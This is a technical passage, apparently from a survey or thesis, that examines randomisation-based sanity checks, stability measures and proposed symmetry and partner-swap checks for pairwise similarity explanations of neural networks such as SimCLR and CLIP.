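*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the randomisation check can favour worse explanations. In tests of three classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less under randomisation than gradient-based methods, but were clearly better at finding the regions that, when blurred, lowered the classifier's output.

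One cause is noise. A common measure of how similar two heatmaps are, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a small area, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returns random numbers therefore gets nearly the best possible score. Running it twice on the unchanged model would expose the problem, but this precaution doesn't work for gradients. Their noise comes from the network itself and is the same each time.

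The other cause is that randomisation leaves part of the model unchanged. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised everything above layer 12. Smooth areas such as grass and a lake's surface remained irrelevant. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful heatmap must give it a value near zero before and after randomisation.

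Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every value in one group is at least ten times any value in the other. The paper's theorem implies that, with random weights, the weaker group's total exceeds a positive total from the stronger group at most about 3% of the time.

In ResNet-34, skip connections carry information around individual layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of these layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones. The LRP heatmap also hardly changed, which was correct because the model itself had changed little.

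They conclude that the check should only give a yes-or-no answer about whether randomisation affects an explanation, and should not rank the methods that pass. They also suggest ignoring features to which the model doesn't respond, and measuring only the part of the explanation that randomisation should affect. They acknowledge that this is hard to define in general and may require a different procedure for each type of network.

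Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two other revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole model at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. They report that both are more reliable than the original test. For a pairwise map, however, a rise in complexity would not show that the original pairs were correct.

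The original procedure remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between explanations before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. This conclusion is too strong, because noise would also give a low similarity. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) more cautiously calls the check a necessary condition. That is still too strong if a tester requires a large change, because a faithful explanation should change little when the model changes little.

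### Sanity checks on pairs of heatmaps

Sammani and colleagues applied cascading randomisation to seven variants of their methods for explaining the similarity of two images. They randomised the model from the top layer down and recomputed both heatmaps after each step. The heatmaps lost their recognisable content and eventually became zero, at layer 18 in their example. They concluded that all seven variants had passed the test.

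This rules out a method that works like an edge detector, but little more. Sammani and colleagues judged the changes by eye and did not report how much the similarity scores changed. A heatmap of zeros may mean only that the randomised network no longer produces a useful signal. Two of their methods, Conditional and Pairwise Occlusion, calculate relevance from the model's responses to covered images, so they were almost certain to pass. The check also used two separate heatmaps rather than a pairwise map, so it could not test which regions the methods matched.

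They also measured maximum sensitivity, which is the largest change in an explanation when a tester adds a little noise to the input. If E(x) is the explanation of input x, and δ is noise no larger than a chosen limit r, the usual definition is

max ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The table shows some of the results, where a lower value means a more stable explanation. The version labelled "G" uses guided backpropagation, and "N" appears to mean that the method also averages over noisy copies of the image.

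| Method | SimCLRv2 | SimCLRv2, double width | SimSiam | MoCov3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 1.386 | 1.799 | 2.306 | 3.121 |
| Smooth-Grad | 1.208 | 1.257 | 2.534 | 3.317 |
| Averaged Transforms | 1.581 | 1.910 | 1.876 | 2.772 |
| Averaged Transforms (G) | 1.448 | 2.301 | 1.711 | 2.270 |
| Averaged Transforms (N) | 0.923 | 0.976 | 1.907 | 2.186 |

A version of Averaged Transforms, the paper's own method, had the lowest value on every model, though it was not always the same version. Without either addition, Averaged Transforms was less stable than Input × Gradient on both SimCLRv2 models.

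A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. An explanation that never changes would get a perfect maximum sensitivity score of zero, and averaging over noisy copies of the input makes an explanation more stable whether or not it is right. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomised a classifier layer by layer and found that maximum sensitivity hardly changed, so it gave almost no indication that the model had lost what it had learned. Infidelity, the error in the output changes that an explanation predicts, rose sharply from the second or third layer.

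### One encoder or two

Randomising a similarity model raises a question that doesn't arise for a classifier, namely whether the two inputs still go through the same encoder afterwards. Suppose the last layer multiplies a vector by a matrix W, and the tester replaces the entries of W with independent random numbers that have mean 0 and variance 1/k, where k is the number of embedding dimensions. If both inputs use the same random W, then for any two vectors u and v entering the layer,

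E[(Wu) · (Wv)] = u · v

where E is the average over random draws. The random layer therefore roughly preserves the similarity that the trained layers below have computed. With 512 dimensions and vectors of length one, the typical error is only 0.04 to 0.06. If the trained last layer also left this similarity mostly intact, a faithful R should hardly change.

If the two inputs are instead multiplied by different random matrices, the average is zero, and any match between them is accidental. This normally happens when a tester randomises both encoders of CLIP. To see the difference, suppose that in the earlier example of "dogs chase cats" and "puppies sleep", a new last layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

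| Pair | Original | Both encoders rotated | Only the first rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, puppies | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| chase, puppies | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| cats, puppies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score of the two sentences | 6 | 6 | −2 |

Integrated Gradients passed the randomisation check for classifiers when its relevance values kept their signs, but keeping the signs is also less effective with a shared encoder. If randomisation reverses the sign of an embedding dimension, BiLRP's heatmaps for that dimension change sign for both inputs. BiLRP multiplies the two heatmaps, so the reversals cancel and R stays the same.

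With a dual encoder, the tester can randomise the image encoder, the text encoder or both. Randomising only the image encoder should destroy the learned links between patches and words. But a word that strongly influences the text embedding may still have large entries in R, now with arbitrary signs. A correlation of absolute values could therefore stay high even though those links are gone.

### Correspondences in a random network

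An untrained network can relate similar inputs to each other, and *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence of this. The paper is about explaining a classifier's prediction by showing similar training examples, so only its randomisation test is relevant to pairwise maps.

One sanity check ranked the training examples by similarity to a test input, once using a trained classifier and once using a randomly initialised one, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. It used 500 test inputs and was repeated ten times. Similarity between the raw inputs gave a correlation of exactly 1 because it doesn't depend on the model.

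The cosine similarity of the last hidden layer passed the test, with correlations near zero. The dot product of the same layer failed, as did all three measures that used every hidden layer. Some correlations for these measures exceeded 0.7 on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and the Vehicle dataset of numerical measurements. The random networks therefore preserved much of the trained networks' similarity ranking.

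Hanawa and colleagues compared whole inputs rather than patches or words, so applying their result to R is an inference. But if a random encoder gives two similar patches similar embeddings, a map that links the patches may be faithful to that encoder. A tester who expects every link to disappear would wrongly reject the map.

The argument is especially clear for text. A language model first looks up a vector for each token in a table. Even if the table contains random numbers, every occurrence of "man" gets the same vector, while the vectors of different words are almost at right angles (with 768 numbers per vector, their cosine is typically within 0.04 of zero). If an encoder only added up these vectors, its score for two sentences would come almost entirely from identical words, so a faithful R would still link "man" with "man" after complete randomisation. Attention and position information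 may weaken this effect in a real encoder.

### Comparing the change in R with the change in the model

A tester can settle such cases by measuring how much randomisation changes the model's own pair effects. In this proposal, the tester computes the mixed differences described earlier for the trained and the randomised model, using the same masks, and correlates the two sets. The tester then does the same for R. The correlations in this table are invented.

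| Mixed differences before and after | R before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | R changes about as much as the model |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | R changes too much, perhaps because of noise |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | R fails to follow the change in the model |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | R follows the model or consists of noise |

The tester can distinguish the two possibilities in the last row by correlating the new R with the new mixed differences. If the new R is noise, the correlation should be near zero. This also helps with the first row, because R and the model could change by the same amount but in different places.

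Redundant features and unsuitable fill-in values limit this comparison, as they limit any test that uses mixed differences. A heavily randomised network may also respond so weakly to masking that its mixed differences are mostly rounding error. In that case, the tester should stop at an earlier layer.

### Changing the partner input

The remaining checks are specific to pairs and do not change the weights. One proposed check is to keep the first input, replace its partner and see whether the pattern of row sums changes. The table shows the correct row sums for "dogs chase cats" with three partners, using the same word vectors as before.

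| Partner | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppies sleep | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| cats | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| sleep | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A method that only describes what matters for the first sentence's embedding would return the same pattern in every row, and the check would reveal this. But the pattern need not change with every new partner. "Puppies sleep" and "cats" have embeddings that point in the same direction, so their rows differ only in size. The tester should therefore mask the first sentence's words one at a time with each partner and compare the row sums with the actual drops in the score.

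With this addition, the check can also catch some wrong pairings. In the dog-and-ball example, suppose the second photograph now contains only the dog. A method that always matches an object with the other kind, as in map B, would link the ball in the first photograph to the remaining dog. It would predict a drop of 2 when that ball is removed, but the actual drop is 0.

The check still misses map C, because a map built by multiplying two correct heatmaps has the right row sums for every partner.

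### Exchanging the inputs and comparing an input with itself

When both inputs use the same encoder, exchanging them doesn't change the score. It should only turn the rows of R into columns:

R(x′, x) = R(x, x′)ᵀ

where the raised T means that rows and columns trade places. The tester can subtract one side from the other and divide the size of the difference by the size of R. A large result may come from a programming error or from using different fill-in values for the two inputs.

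Methods that fit R to random masks will unavoidably show some difference. Running the method twice without swapping the inputs shows how much of it comes from the choice of masks. BiLRP, Hessian × Product and integrated Jacobians satisfy the equation automatically if they use the same settings for both inputs, so a failure would suggest a software bug.

The check misses every error that treats the two inputs alike. Swapping the rows and columns of maps A, B and C leaves them unchanged, so all three pass. The check does not apply to CLIP, whose encoders take different kinds of input. It also does not apply to MoCov3 in its training form, which uses one encoder with an extra prediction layer and a second encoder updated as a moving average of the first. Both this check and the next are proposals based on the symmetry of the score.

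*Comparing an input with itself.* If both inputs are the same and go through the same encoder, R should be symmetric. A stricter requirement follows from the formula for the mixed difference. The value for a feature paired with itself is the dot product of a vector with itself, so it can't be negative. For any two features, the values must also satisfy

Rᵢⱼ² ≤ Rᵢᵢ Rⱼⱼ

The check catches features that software has put in the wrong place. The left side of this table repeats the correct map for "dogs chase cats" compared with itself. The right side shows the same map with the last column moved to the front and the others shifted one place to the right.

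| | dogs | chase | cats | dogs, shifted | chase, shifted | cats, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| chase | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cats | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The shifted map has the same total and row sums as the correct one, so neither conservation nor a deletion test on the first input would detect the mistake. But the map is not symmetric, because the value for "dogs" with "chase" is 4 and the value for "chase" with "dogs" is 0. In a photograph divided into small patches, a shift of one column would be hard to see.

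When an input is compared with itself, a method that links every position only to itself would pass the check, even if the model also matched features in different places. The check is also unsuitable for first-order gradients of cosine similarity, because identical inputs have the maximum score of 1, where the gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank. Second-order methods avoid this problem because the interaction between the inputs is generally not zero.

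### Maps built without the encoder

A final control compares R with a map that uses only the raw inputs. Each entry in this map could be the similarity of two patches' colours for images, or of two tokens' vectors before the first layer for text. If R is almost identical to this map for many inputs, R may reflect surface likeness instead of what the encoder computes.

Published work already uses similar controls. Hanawa and colleagues included raw-input similarity, which had to fail their randomisation test. Vasileiou and Eberle's token-embedding baseline served as a control on the noun-counting task, although token vectors are not entirely independent of the model because training changes them too.

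The level of agreement with the control doesn't prove whether R is right, since a model may really match identical words or colours, and noise would also disagree with the control. The most useful pairs are those that R and the control rate very differently, such as "harp" and "keyboard". The tester can compute the mixed difference for each of these pairs to see which map is closer to the model.
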